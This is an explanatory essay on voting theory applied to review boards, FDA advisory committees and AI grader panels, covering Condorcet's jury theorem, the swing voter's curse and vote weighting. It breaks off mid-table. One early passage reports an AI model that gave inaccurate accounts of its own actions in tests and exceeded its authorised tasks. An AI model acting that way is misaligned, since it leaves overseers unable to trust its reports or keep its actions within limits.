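# Do review boards and grader panels with uninformed members reach sound collective judgements?

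## What boards and panels decide, and what it means to be uninformed

Organisations ask review boards, advisory committees and grader panels to judge cases as a group, such as whether a drug works, whether an AI model is safe enough to release, or which of two pieces of work is better. Few such groups consist only of people who know the case well. Specialists in one field often have to weigh evidence from another, and some members are there to represent patients or the public. Since the eighteenth century, mathematicians, and later economists and psychologists, have argued about how the votes of people who know little affect the quality of the result.

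### Three bodies at work

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a Safety Advisory Group that reviews its most capable models before release. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's April 2025 policy on severe risks, the company's leadership appoints the members for one-year terms. They read reports on what a model can do in areas such as biological weapons and cyberattack, and on the safeguards around it. The policy's decision-making rules do not mention voting. The chair makes any final decision the group needs, and the group advises the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. Test scores alone do not settle whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 describes as partly a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI made a decision of this general kind in September 2026, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it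 had planned to launch in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had given inaccurate accounts of its own actions in some tests, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines, consults outside advisers about drugs when the evidence is hard to interpret or the public is divided. Its committee for cancer drugs has a core of at least thirteen voting members. According to FDA's *Advisory Committee; Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Renewal* (2026), they come from several branches of oncology and from biostatistics, and the agency can add temporary voting members where expertise is missing. Any consumer or industry representatives do not vote.

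Members of FDA committees can read the agency's own analysis before they meet. Before a July 2026 meeting on deramiocel, a cell therapy for heart disease in people with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, FDA staff had concluded that the main trial missed its primary goal, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA panel rejects Duchenne therapy over efficacy concerns*. The committee voted 9 to 3 against. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) describes a usual meeting day. The agency and the company present their data, members question them and debate, and then members vote yes, no or abstain on questions that FDA fixed in advance. Since 2007 they have all voted at the same time. On one day in May 2025, the cancer committee voted 8 to 0 that the evidence did not support a prostate cancer combination, and 5 to 4 against a bladder cancer drug. If one member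 of that majority of five had switched, the committee's advice on the bladder drug would have changed.

Panels that grade AI output make many smaller judgements. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on office tasks from 44 occupations. For each task, experts in the occupation read the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more finished pieces of work without labels showing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Three graders judged each sample, and the researchers turned the rankings into a win rate for each model, without a joint verdict on any item.

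### What a member knows

If a case has one right answer, yes or no, a member's *competence* is the probability that the member, judging alone, gives the right answer. A *signal* is a private piece of evidence that points to the right answer with a known probability, called its strength. A scan that points to the right answer seven times in ten has a strength of 0.7, and a scan with a strength of 0.5 would be worthless. Two members make *independent errors* if, given the true answer, a mistake by one does not change the probability of a mistake by the other. If each has a competence of 0.8 whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong in 4 cases out of 100 (0.2 × 0.2). If they keep the same competence but both repeat the same source, both will be wrong in 20 cases out of 100.

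An *uninformed member* is one whose judgement on the case at hand is no better than a guess from what everyone already knows. That guess can often be right. If four in five of the drugs that reach a committee deserve approval, and everyone knows this, a member who ignores the evidence and always votes yes has a competence of 0.8. A good track record is therefore evidence of knowledge only if it is better than the record such guessing would produce.

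The same person can also be informed in one case and uninformed in another. OpenAI notes that the outside specialists who may advise its safety group, such as those in biological risk, are not necessarily experts in AI. A virologist could know better than anyone else in the room whether a laboratory protocol is dangerous, but have no idea whether the testers got the model to show everything it could do.

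A *partly informed member* has only some of the relevant evidence, or has evidence that can mislead. Most members of expert committees are probably partly informed. In July 2026 an FDA committee voted 10 to 3 for RP1, an immunotherapy for advanced melanoma. BioSpace's *Replimune overcomes ‘messy data’ to secure positive adcomm vote for melanoma therapy* quotes a patient representative, Diane Aronson, who voted no because she found the results and the criteria for measuring tumours troubling. Lawrence Schwartz, who chairs radiology at a large cancer hospital, called the data messy and voted yes. Their job titles are weak evidence of what each knew about this trial, since Aronson's worry was close to that of the FDA's own reviewers, who had found the tumour-response results unreliable and hard to interpret.

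A vote can also fail to reflect partial evidence. Suppose again that four in five drugs deserve approval, and that one member has a signal of strength 0.7 pointing to rejection. After weighing the signal against the general record, the member should still put the chance that the drug deserves approval at 63 per cent (0.8 × 0.3, against 0.2 × 0.7 for rejection). So the member votes yes, like the one who slept. If a colleague has a separate signal of the same strength, also against the drug, and the two share what they know, the chance drops to 42 per cent and both should vote no.

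A *biased member* favours one answer whatever the evidence. Outsiders can suspect bias more easily than they can show it. In July 2026, FDA advisers voted 8 to 6 to let pharmacies make BPC-157, an unproven peptide that sellers promote for healing injuries. The health secretary's office had nominated eight new members before the hearing. Six of them had sold peptide products, and all six voted in favour, according to HealthDay's *FDA Advisers Dismiss Safety Warnings, Back Four Peptide Treatments* (2026). Bias would produce that pattern, but so would an honest belief among people who work with the products. A single vote cannot separate the two, because the test is how the same people would have voted on different evidence. Federal rules, which GAO's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026) summarises, bar members from meetings that could affect their financial interest, which is easier to check than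 whether evidence could change their vote.

A member can be cautious without being biased. If they demand stronger evidence for a release than for a delay because they think a wrong release would do more harm, their judgement still depends on the evidence. OpenAI reports similar caution in treating models as past a capability threshold when it could not rule out that they were.

Finally, a capable, attentive and fair member may still go wrong because of *misleading evidence that others share*. Everyone who voted on deramiocel had access to the same FDA analysis. If it had contained a serious mistake, a large majority would most likely have chosen the wrong answer, and the size of the majority would have looked like confirmation. Graders can also share misleading cues. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but warn that style may have revealed the models, since OpenAI's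 outputs often used em dashes and Grok, a rival model, occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders with the same prejudice about a model could then make the same mistake without discussing it.

Uninformed members who guess at random split their votes between the two answers, whereas each extra member with the same misleading document adds a vote for the same wrong answer. Uninformed members can also vote mostly for one side if they all fall back on the same obvious guess.

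### Accuracy and agreement

Accuracy is being right; agreement is giving the same answer. Suppose two graders each pass or fail ten AI answers:

| Items | Right verdict | Grader A | Grader B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | pass | pass | pass | agree, both right |
| 4–5 | fail | fail | fail | agree, both right |
| 6–9 | fail | pass | pass | agree, both wrong |
| 10 | fail | fail | pass | disagree, only A right |

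A and B agree on 9 of the 10 items, but A is right on only 6 and B on 5. Someone who gave all ten a failing grade without reading them would have been right on 7.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on how people label and score data for AI, and interviewed ten researchers who do such work. They argue that teams too often take agreement as proof of quality. Agreement bears on reliability, which is whether a measurement comes out the same when repeated. It does not establish validity, which is whether the measurement is correct, because graders can share a flawed assumption or misread a vague instruction in the same way. Teams use agreement because they can calculate it from two sets of verdicts without knowing the truth. Some treat the majority verdict as the truth, which here would make four shared mistakes the standard for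 everyone else. In GDPval, the human experts agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time and an automated grader agreed with them 66 per cent of the time, but neither figure measures how often the verdicts were correct.

Some agreement is luck. Two graders who pass nearly everything will agree on most items even if neither reads a word. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes this luck out. It compares the agreement that the graders reached with the agreement they would reach if each kept the same share of passes and fails but handed them out at random:

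kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. In the table, A passes 7 items in 10 and B passes 8, so chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or about 0.74. Many research teams would be content with that. Kappa doesn't reflect the four mistakes that A and B share, because the formula doesn't use the correct verdicts.

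Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of graders and with missing verdicts, and when graders give scores on a scale, it can count small disagreements less than large ones. For the table, alpha is 0.75.

Kappa can be low when nearly all items deserve the same verdict, even if the graders are mostly right. Suppose 99 out of 100 answers deserve a pass, and two graders both catch the one bad answer but each wrongly fail four good ones, with no overlap. They agree on 92 items, and each is right on 96. Two people who each failed five answers at random would agree on 90.5 on average. Kappa is only 0.16 because the graders' eight disagreements use up most of the remaining 9.5. The low figure is partly reasonable, since a batch with one bad answer gives little evidence that the graders can tell bad from good,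 but reading it as poor accuracy would be a mistake.

### When a judgement counts as sound

Some grading work has an answer key, and a sound verdict is one that matches it. The key often consists of "gold labels", which are experts' verdicts on a sample of the items. Harvey and colleagues point out that the truth behind these labels may be unknown or contested, and that nobody would need graders if the truth were available for every item. GDPval had no answer key. Its experts often weighed style, format and appearance along with correctness, so their preference was the standard.

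The truth about a drug may emerge years after its approval. Merck withdrew its anti-inflammatory Vioxx in 2004, and critics accused the FDA of having failed to assess the drug's real risks. Urfalino and Costa recount that an advisory committee voted narrowly in favour of Vioxx in February 2005, and that a study for *The New York Times* then found that ten of its 32 members had financial ties to drug companies. Later events test approvals far better than refusals, because nobody can observe how a good drug performs on the market if it never gets there. A bad outcome also does not prove that the panel judged badly, since it may have correctly read the evidence available at the time. Urfalino and Costa report that the FDA follows its committees in 70 per cent of cases, but this figure measures how often the two bodies agree rather than how often they are right.

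We may never learn whether a safety board judged a danger correctly. Nobody will observe what GPT-6.1 Astra would have done if the public had been able to use it in October 2026. If a company releases a model and no disaster follows, the danger may still have been real, because a one-in-a-hundred chance usually doesn't happen. Outsiders can examine the board's process in such cases. They can check whether the relevant evidence reached the members and whether different evidence would have changed their answer, though a board could pass both checks and still be wrong.

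There are four main views on what a group should do about its uninformed members. The first is that it need do nothing, because in a large enough group their errors cancel out and the informed members decide the result. The second is that uninformed members should abstain, since their votes matter mainly when they would overturn better informed ones. The third is that everyone should vote, but the votes of more competent members should count for more. The fourth is that members should discuss the question before voting, so that those with evidence can inform the rest.

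## The view that enough votes cancel out ignorance

The most hopeful of these views is that a large enough group does not need to do anything about its uninformed members. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political philosopher, published a mathematical proof supporting this view in 1785, in his work on majority decisions. The mathematics is not in dispute, but it may not help a board of ten or fifteen people.

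### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose that an odd number of members, N, vote on a question with two possible answers, one of them right. They all have the same competence p, their errors are independent, and the majority decides. The majority is right if at least m = (N + 1)/2 members are right. Its accuracy is therefore the probability of exactly m right votes, plus the probability of exactly m + 1, and so on up to N. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, give the formula as

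P(N) = Σ C(N, h) × p^h × (1 − p)^(N − h), summed over h = m, m + 1, …, N

where C(N, h) is the number of ways to pick the h members who are right.

If three members each have a competence of 0.8, all three are right with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority is right 89.6 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for each member alone. With five such members the figure is 94.2 per cent, and with thirteen it is over 99 per cent. If the thirteen or more core members of the FDA's cancer committee all had a competence of 0.8 and their errors were independent, the committee would give wrong advice less than once in a hundred votes.

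Condorcet's theorem is that if each member's chance of being right, p, is above one half, the majority's accuracy rises with each added pair of members and tends to 1 as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. The more votes there are, the closer the share of right answers comes to p, and the less likely that share is to fall below one half. This holds even if p is only 0.51, so supporters of this view do not worry much about members who know little. McMurray (2013), in *Aggregating Information by Voting*, credits Condorcet with the insight that many poorly informed voters can together be better informed than any expert.

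If members' errors are independent given the true answer, the competence assumption requires members to be right more often than not both when a drug deserves approval and when it doesn't. Being right more often than not overall isn't enough. If four in five drugs deserve approval, thirteen members who always vote yes each have a competence of 0.8, but their majority is also right only 80 per cent of the time, because they all fail on the same fifth of the drugs.

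Under the same assumptions, the margin of a vote determines how far to trust it. Suppose the two answers were equally likely beforehand and each member has a competence of 0.8. Each vote then multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 4 (0.8 ÷ 0.2), and opposing votes cancel in pairs. A 5 to 4 vote, like the cancer committee's on the bladder drug, therefore leaves odds of 4 to 1, the same as a single member's opinion would give. An 8 to 0 vote gives odds of 65,536 to 1. That figure is not credible for a real committee, most likely because members' errors are not independent.

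### Members of unequal competence

Condorcet's assumption that everyone is equally competent is unnecessary. Grofman and colleagues report that if errors are independent and average competence stays at some level above one half, the probability that the majority is right tends to 1 as the group grows, however unequal the members are. Owen, Grofman and Feld prove this in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*. According to Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, the result holds even if the average falls towards one half as the group grows, as long as the excess over one half shrinks more slowly than 1 divided by the square root of the group's size. The group can therefore include many uninformed members, since people who vote by coin toss pull the average towards one half but never below it.

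There is some reason to expect an average above one half. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that a little information helps a lot when there are only two options, because the first few facts a person learns are the most useful. A patient representative who has read only the FDA's summary of a trial might do much better than chance. But Miller was writing about elections, and in the hard cases that the FDA takes to its committees, the first few facts may well be misleading.

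Supporters of the view also cannot simply assume that voters are competent. In *On the Probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, Romaniega Sancho (2021) examines what to expect without evidence about the voters. If each voter's competence is drawn at random from a distribution with a mean of one half, the probability that majority accuracy tends to 1 as voters are added is zero. The average competence of N such voters is typically within about 1/√N of one half, above or below, which is too close for accuracy to tend to 1. The case for trusting real voters therefore has to come from evidence about how competent they are, though the result does not show that they are incompetent.

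A small panel can do worse than a coin toss even when its members' average competence is above one half. Grofman and colleagues give the example of a member who is always right and two with a competence of 0.28. The average is 0.52, but 51.8 per cent of the time the two weak members are both wrong and outvote the expert. Feld and Grofman (1984), in *The accuracy of group majority decisions in groups with added members*, prove that if no member is worse than a coin toss, the majority is at least as accurate as the average member, though this is a low standard for a board with real experts on it.

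### The miracle of aggregation

The version of the argument that deals most directly with ignorance is called the *miracle of aggregation*. In Romaniega Sancho's formulation, a small share of the members know the answer for certain and everyone else has a competence of exactly one half. Uninformed members have that competence when both answers look equally likely from what everyone knows. Their votes split roughly evenly, so the informed members decide the result. This is an application of the theorem on average competence. If one member in ten knows the answer and the rest toss coins, the average competence is 0.55.

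How well it works depends on size:

| Members | Know the answer | Toss coins | Typical gap between right and wrong coin votes | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 10 | about 3 votes | 62% |
| 101 | 10 | 91 | about 10 votes | 85% |
| 1,001 | 100 | 901 | about 30 votes | over 99.9% |

"Cancel" is a slightly misleading word, because the gap between the coin-tossers' right and wrong votes gets larger as the group grows. But the gap grows only with the square root of the number of coin-tossers, while the number of informed votes grows in proportion to the group. In the group of 1,001, a hundred informed votes easily outweigh a typical gap of thirty. In the group of eleven, the typical gap is three and there is only one informed member. That member decides the result only when the ten coin-tossers split five to five, which happens about a quarter of the time.

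Boards and panels are about the size of the smallest group in the table. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos, in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds*, note that groups that make policy decisions rarely exceed 40 members and are typically much smaller. An electorate of millions could perhaps rely on the number of votes to cancel out ignorance, but a board of eleven would be wrong 38 per cent of the time even with a member who knew the answer and would always have been right alone.

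The miracle also requires the uninformed members to guess at random. If they all make the same wrong guess, they outvote the informed member by ten to one, and in the largest group by 901 to 100, so making the group larger would not help.

### Adding uninformed members to a small panel

A board seldom has members who are certain to be right, so the panel of three with a competence of 0.8 is a fairer test. It is right 89.6 per cent of the time. Suppose that the organisation adds two people who toss coins, which makes three votes out of five a majority:

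- If all three informed members are right (probability 0.512), the coins do not matter.
- If two are right (0.384), at least one coin must land on the right answer, which happens three times in four.
- If only one is right (0.096), both coins must, which happens one time in four.

The total is 0.512 + 0.288 + 0.024, or 82.4 per cent. With four coin-tossers instead of two, accuracy drops to 77.5 per cent, so the organisation would do better to ask any one of its informed members. As more coin-tossers join, accuracy falls towards 50 per cent.

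If the panel settles ties by tossing a coin, adding one coin-tosser lowers its accuracy as much as adding two, because the coin acts as a fifth voter. If the panel adds a fourth member with a competence of 0.8 along with one coin-tosser, its accuracy stays at exactly 89.6 per cent, because the coin-tosser cancels the gain from the new expert.

There is an exact test for when two new members help a panel. Suppose the panel has an odd number of members, each with competence p, and each newcomer has competence q. *Are Two Better than One?* (Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, 2017) bases its proof on the few cases in which the newcomers change the result, which happens only if the panel is split by one vote and both newcomers side with the minority.

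Write k for (N − 1)/2, the number of votes on the losing side of such a split. The panel is wrong by one vote with probability C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(k + 1), and the newcomers rescue it if both are right, which has probability q². It is right by one vote with probability C(N, k) × p^(k + 1) × (1 − p)^k, and they spoil the result if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − q)². After cancelling what the two products share, the newcomers help only if

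(1 − p) × q² > p × (1 − q)²

which is the same as

(q/(1 − q))² > p/(1 − p)

For a panel with a competence of 0.8, the right-hand side is 4, so q/(1 − q) must exceed 2, which means q must exceed two thirds. The threshold for q is about 0.60 when the panel's competence is 0.7 and 0.75 when it is 0.9. For coin-tossers the left-hand side is 1, so they fail the test for any panel whose members do better than chance.

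Panel size no longer appears in the formula. Two coin-tossers never improve a panel's decisions, but they do less harm to a larger panel because it is less often split by one vote. They lower the chance of a correct decision by 7.2 percentage points when added to three members who are each right with probability 0.8, but by only 0.4 points when added to thirteen such members. The larger groups in the table above do better because they contain more people who know the answer, and they would do better still without the coin-tossers.

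The test is easier to pass when the newcomers know a little. If they differ in competence, the test uses the product of their odds, q/(1 − q) for each, instead of the square. In an example from Ben-Yashar and Nitzan, newcomers with competences of 0.6 and 0.65 join a panel whose members are all at 0.7. The product of their odds is 2.79, against 2.33 for an existing member, so they improve the panel even though both are weaker than anyone already on it. If the existing members are unequal, newcomers who pass the test against the strongest of them will improve the panel, though they may also help without passing it. This is good evidence that numbers can make up for limited knowledge, as long as members have some knowledge to begin with.

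Members who are right more than half the time but fail the test can still raise accuracy if enough of them join. When people with a competence of 0.6 join the three members at 0.8, accuracy falls from 89.6 per cent to 86.9 per cent with two newcomers and 86.0 per cent with six. It then starts to recover, but the panel needs 22 newcomers, making 25 members in all, to do better than the original three. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, review earlier work that found the same pattern. Much weaker members can lower accuracy at first, so some committees have a best size beyond which more members make them worse. A panel can also do worse than its best member even if every member is right more than half the time. Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, consider two members at 0.9 and three at 0.6. The majority of these five is right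 87.7 per cent of the time, whereas either of the stronger two would be right 90 per cent of the time alone.

All these calculations hold competence fixed, but enlarging a panel can make its members less competent if they have to share a budget for preparation. Arrhenius and Markström model this with members who start with a 50 per cent chance of being right and improve in proportion to the time they spend on the case. If one person with the whole budget would reach 80 per cent, three people with a third of the time each would reach 60 per cent, and their majority would be right 64.8 per cent of the time. In this model, the larger panel is worth having only if the three learn considerably faster as a group than one person would alone.

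### Why unequal panels can beat equal ones

A result from Feld and Grofman might seem to favour mixing strong and weak members. They prove that if every member is right at least half the time, making the members' competence more unequal while keeping the panel's size and average competence the same never lowers its accuracy and can raise it. The panel of three informed members and two coin-tossers has an average competence of 0.68 and is right 82.4 per cent of the time, while five members with a competence of 0.68 each would be right only 80.9 per cent of the time.

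Close votes are again the reason. If two members start at 0.65 and one rises to 0.8 while the other falls to 0.5, the probability that both are right falls from 0.4225 to 0.40, and the probability that both are wrong falls by the same amount, from 0.1225 to 0.10. When both are right, they can overturn a wrong answer that leads by one vote among the others, and when both are wrong, they can overturn a right answer with the same lead. If the other members are better than chance, right answers lead by one vote more often than wrong ones do, so the panel gains more from the two being wrong together less often than it loses from their being right together less often.

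Arrhenius and Markström point out that an unequal panel can match the average competence of an equal one only if some of its members are better than that average, and these stronger members, not the weak ones, produce the gain. They cite a theorem by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding on the best way to distribute a given amount of competence. For three members with an average of 0.7, the best distribution is two members who are always right and one with a competence of 0.1. This panel never makes a mistake, because the first two members form a correct majority however the third one votes.

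The comparison also holds the average fixed, but when an organisation appoints someone who knows little, its existing experts get no better and the average drops. In the running example, the relevant comparison is between 82.4 per cent with the two coin-tossers and 89.6 per cent without them.

Even a panel's average competence is a poor guide to whom to appoint. Feld and Grofman describe a panel with one coin-tosser and two members who are always right, so its majority is always right. A newcomer who is right 90 per cent of the time is better than the panel's average of 83 per cent, but lowers the panel's accuracy to 97.5 per cent, because the vote is now tied when the newcomer and the coin-tosser are both wrong. If nobody is worse than a coin toss, adding one person is certain to help only if that person is more accurate than the existing panel's majority vote.

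### Condorcet's own warning

Condorcet did not think that size alone made a crowd wise. In a passage quoted in *Des mathématiques pour améliorer la démocratie* (Peyre, 2017), he writes that a very large assembly cannot consist of very enlightened people, and that its members will probably combine great ignorance with many prejudices, sometimes on very important subjects. He concluded that giving a democratic constitution to a people without enlightenment could be dangerous.

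A member who is merely ignorant may do no worse than a coin toss, but one whose prejudice favours the wrong answer will. Condorcet's theorem then works in reverse. If each member has a 0.4 chance of being right and errors are independent, a majority vote is right 35.2 per cent of the time with three members and 24.7 per cent with eleven, and its accuracy tends to zero as the group grows.

The same board may face both situations. Suppose that each member is right 90 per cent of the time on half of its cases, which are straightforward, and 40 per cent of the time on the other half, where the evidence misleads most people. Across all cases, one member is right 65 per cent of the time, a majority of three 66.2 per cent and a majority of eleven 62.3 per cent. Beyond three members, larger panels gain little on the easy cases and lose more on the misleading ones, and an enormous panel would be right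 about half the time. Using simulations and mathematical analysis, Galesic and colleagues also find that moderate-sized groups are often the most accurate when tasks vary in difficulty as real ones do.

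## The view that informed members should decide

Adding two members who vote at random to a panel of three good judges cuts the panel's accuracy from 89.6 to 82.4 per cent. An organisation can avoid that loss without removing anyone by having uninformed members abstain, pass their votes to a colleague, or accept less weight for their votes. The calculations behind these remedies mostly assume that members know how competent they and their colleagues are.

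### Why an uninformed member might abstain

Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1996), in *The Swing Voter's Curse*, argued that people who know little can have good reason to abstain even when voting is no trouble. They wanted to explain why Americans who go to the polls often leave part of the ballot blank. In Illinois in 1994, about 3.1 million people voted for governor but only 2.1 million voted on a constitutional amendment, although it came first on the ballot. The trouble of getting to the polls cannot explain the difference, because the people who skipped the amendment were already there.

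A *pivotal vote* is one that changes the outcome, given how everyone else voted. Only a pivotal vote makes a difference, so members should ask what is likely to be true if theirs is pivotal. Feddersen and Pesendorfer compare this to bidding for an oil lease whose value nobody knows exactly. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the value, so a sensible bidder allows for that before making an offer.

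If one member of a three-person panel knows the answer and the other two have no idea, the panel is right every time when those two abstain. If they vote by tossing coins instead, they outvote the informed member whenever both coins land on the wrong answer, so the panel is right 75 per cent of the time.

When one uninformed member abstains, the other's vote either agrees with the informed member's and changes nothing, or disagrees and produces a tie. If a coin settles ties, the panel gets half of the tied cases wrong. The uninformed vote therefore matters only when it is mistaken, which is called the *swing voter's curse*. But abstaining helps only if both uninformed members do it. If one keeps guessing, the panel is right 75 per cent of the time whether the other guesses or abstains.

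Voting can still be a mistake for uninformed members who have a good general guess. In Feddersen and Pesendorfer's example, everyone knows that the existing policy has a 90 per cent chance of being better than a new one, and at least one voter knows for certain which is better. Suppose all the uninformed voters choose the existing policy. One of them can change the result only if somebody has voted for the new policy. Only informed voters do that, and only when the new policy is better, so an uninformed vote matters only when the guess is wrong. If a panel of three has one informed member, it is right 90 per cent of the time when the other two follow the guess and 100 per cent of the time when they abstain. The uninformed voters cannot solve this by all voting for the new policy, because each would then have a reason to switch back.

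Feddersen and Pesendorfer's general result is that, in electorates of uncertain size with some informed voters, an uninformed voter who is indifferent between voting for either answer does strictly better by abstaining. Informed votes all go to the right answer, so the wrong answer is more likely to be one vote behind than the right answer is. An uninformed vote is therefore more likely to bring the wrong answer up to a tie than the right one. Fey and Kim (2000), in *The Swing Voter's Curse: Comment*, pointed out an error in the published proof and supplied a correct one.

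Few boards have a member who knows the answer for certain, but the curse also applies when the better informed members are fallible. If a coin-tosser joins three members with a competence of 0.8, the extra vote can matter only when the three split 2 to 1. The majority in such a split is right four times in five, so a coin-tosser who sides with the dissenter is usually helping the wrong answer. Even a newcomer with a competence of 0.7 should abstain here, because the odds that their own judgement is right are only 7 to 3, while the odds that the majority is right are 4 to 1.

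Abstaining is a poor policy if it is likely that nobody knows the answer. Suppose that four in five drugs deserve approval and a coin toss settles ties. If all three members of a panel are uninformed and abstain, the panel is right half the time. If one of them votes yes instead, it is right 80 per cent of the time, a gain of 30 percentage points. But if exactly one of that member's colleagues knows the answer, voting yes lowers the panel's accuracy by 10 points, because it ties the vote on the one drug in five that deserves rejection. If uninformed colleagues abstain, voting yes is better when each colleague has less than a 60 per cent chance of knowing the answer, and abstaining is better when the chance is higher.

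### Voting against a biased bloc

Abstaining can also be a mistake if some colleagues are biased. Suppose that a panel has one member who knows the answer, one who always votes yes and one who is uninformed, and that both answers are equally likely. If the uninformed member abstains, the panel is always right when the answer is yes, but it ties when the answer is no. If ties are decided correctly half the time, the panel is right 75 per cent of the time overall. If the uninformed member knows about the bias and always votes no, that vote cancels the biased one and the panel is right every time.

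If the panel has a second uninformed member, the two may both vote no when only one should. The panel is always right if exactly one of them votes no, but right only 75 per cent of the time if both do or neither does. If they cannot agree beforehand which of them will vote no, their best plan is for each to do so with probability one half, which makes the panel right 87.5 per cent of the time.

Battaglini, Morton and Palfrey (2005), in *The Swing Voter's Curse in the Laboratory*, worked out the corresponding probabilities for a larger group. Seven members want the right answer, and each has a one in four chance of knowing it. The group's total also includes some biased votes, which always go to answer A. The two answers are equally likely. These are the probabilities with which an uninformed member should vote for B, given that the others do the same:

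| Biased votes for A | Probability of voting for B | Average number of offsetting votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 4.0 |

Otherwise the member abstains. On average, 5.25 of the seven members are uninformed, and multiplying this by the probabilities gives the last column. The uninformed members cast almost exactly enough votes to cancel those of the biased members, which leaves the decision to the informed members.

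The argument again depends on the pivotal case. If A and B are level even though two of A's votes carry no information, it is more likely that some of B's votes came from people who know that B is right. This can outweigh a prior belief that A is more likely to be right. When the odds in favour of A are 5 to 4, the two probabilities fall only to 0.33 and 0.73, so uninformed members often vote for the answer they think less likely. To an outsider reading the votes one at a time, that would look like incompetence. Battaglini and colleagues found that students in the laboratory did move in the predicted direction.

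The idea of offsetting comes from Feddersen and Pesendorfer, who illustrate it with an electorate in which 36 per cent always support one candidate and 28 per cent always support the other. The remaining 36 per cent are independents, and one in ten of them is informed. Enough uninformed independents vote for the second candidate to close the gap of 8 percentage points, and the rest, about 24 per cent of the electorate, abstain. If there are too few uninformed independents to close the gap, they all vote for the candidate with fewer loyal supporters. When the electorate is large and the share of independents exceeds the gap, the winner is almost surely the candidate a fully informed electorate would have chosen.

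On a real committee, it is hard to know who is biased, as the peptide sellers who voted for BPC-157 were. Suppose an uninformed member joins three good judges, wrongly suspects one of them of always favouring yes, and always votes no to cancel out that judge's vote. If each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, both answers are equally likely and ties are broken at random, the panel's accuracy drops from 89.6 to 82.4 per cent, the same drop as if the uninformed member had voted by tossing a coin.

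Research on animals could be read as another argument for having uninformed members. In *Uninformed Individuals Promote Democratic Consensus in Animal Groups* (2011), Couzin, Ioannou and colleagues simulated groups that had to move together to one of two places. Six members preferred one place and five preferred the other. If the five had a strong enough preference, they usually got their way, but adding members with no preference returned control to the six. The added members tended to do what most of their neighbours were doing, which strengthened even a slight majority. The effect faded when there were very many of them, because random movement took over.

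The researchers then trained golden shiners, a schooling fish, to swim towards a blue or a yellow target. Shiners already prefer yellow, and five fish trained on yellow could dominate six trained on blue. When the school also contained five or ten untrained fish, the six trained on blue won more often. When the larger group was trained on yellow, it won 72 per cent of trials, and untrained fish made no detectable difference.

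These results concern whose preference wins rather than accuracy, since neither target was the right answer. Couzin and colleagues stress that the effect weakens a strong minority whatever the merit of its view. If two specialists had found a fatal flaw in a drug trial and argued hard against approval, other members who went along with the majority would make the panel less accurate. The mechanism also differs from that in the voting models, where uninformed members abstain or vote against a bloc they know to be biased.

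### Passing votes to a colleague

Uninformed members can instead hand their votes to someone they trust. Suppose the two coin-tossers in the panel of five each delegate to one of the three members with a competence of 0.8. If they choose different people, two members have two votes each and the third has one, but any two can still outvote the other. The panel is then right 89.6 per cent of the time, the same as if the coin-tossers had abstained. If both choose the same person, that person has three of the five votes and decides alone, so accuracy drops to 80 per cent, which is lower than if they had voted by coin toss. If each chooses at random among the three, the average is 86.4 per cent.

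Delegation can therefore lower accuracy even when every vote goes to a more competent person, because it can leave other competent people without a say. It also requires members to identify a better informed colleague, which people in experiments do not always manage to do.

*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) compares delegation with partial abstention, in which people cast only some of the votes they hold. Strnad's main examples are online organisations that run on software and let people vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. Judging the methods by how often a group would reach the right answer, Strnad finds that partial abstention is a strong method and that delegation has inherent weaknesses. However, Strnad assumes that everyone wants the correct decision and can calculate exactly how likely they are to be right. These assumptions are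 deliberately generous, so a method that does badly under them is unlikely to work in practice, but doing well under them is weaker evidence that a method would work.

### How much each vote should count

If competence is known, there is an exact formula for the best weights. Suppose that the two answers are equally likely beforehand, errors are independent, and member i has competence pᵢ whichever answer is right. If yes is right, the probability of the observed votes is the product of pᵢ for everyone who voted yes and 1 − pᵢ for everyone who voted no. If no is right, pᵢ and 1 − pᵢ change places. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the odds in favour of yes:

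odds = (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the yes voters) ÷ (product of pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ) over the no voters)

The panel should answer yes if these odds are above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so each vote should carry the weight

wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

and the side with the larger total should win. This picks the more probable answer for every possible pattern of votes, so no other way of counting the same votes can be right more often. The economists Nitzan and Paroush published the result in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982), and Shapley and Grofman presented it two years later. With natural logarithms, the weights are:

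| Competence | Odds of being right | Weight |
|---|---|---|
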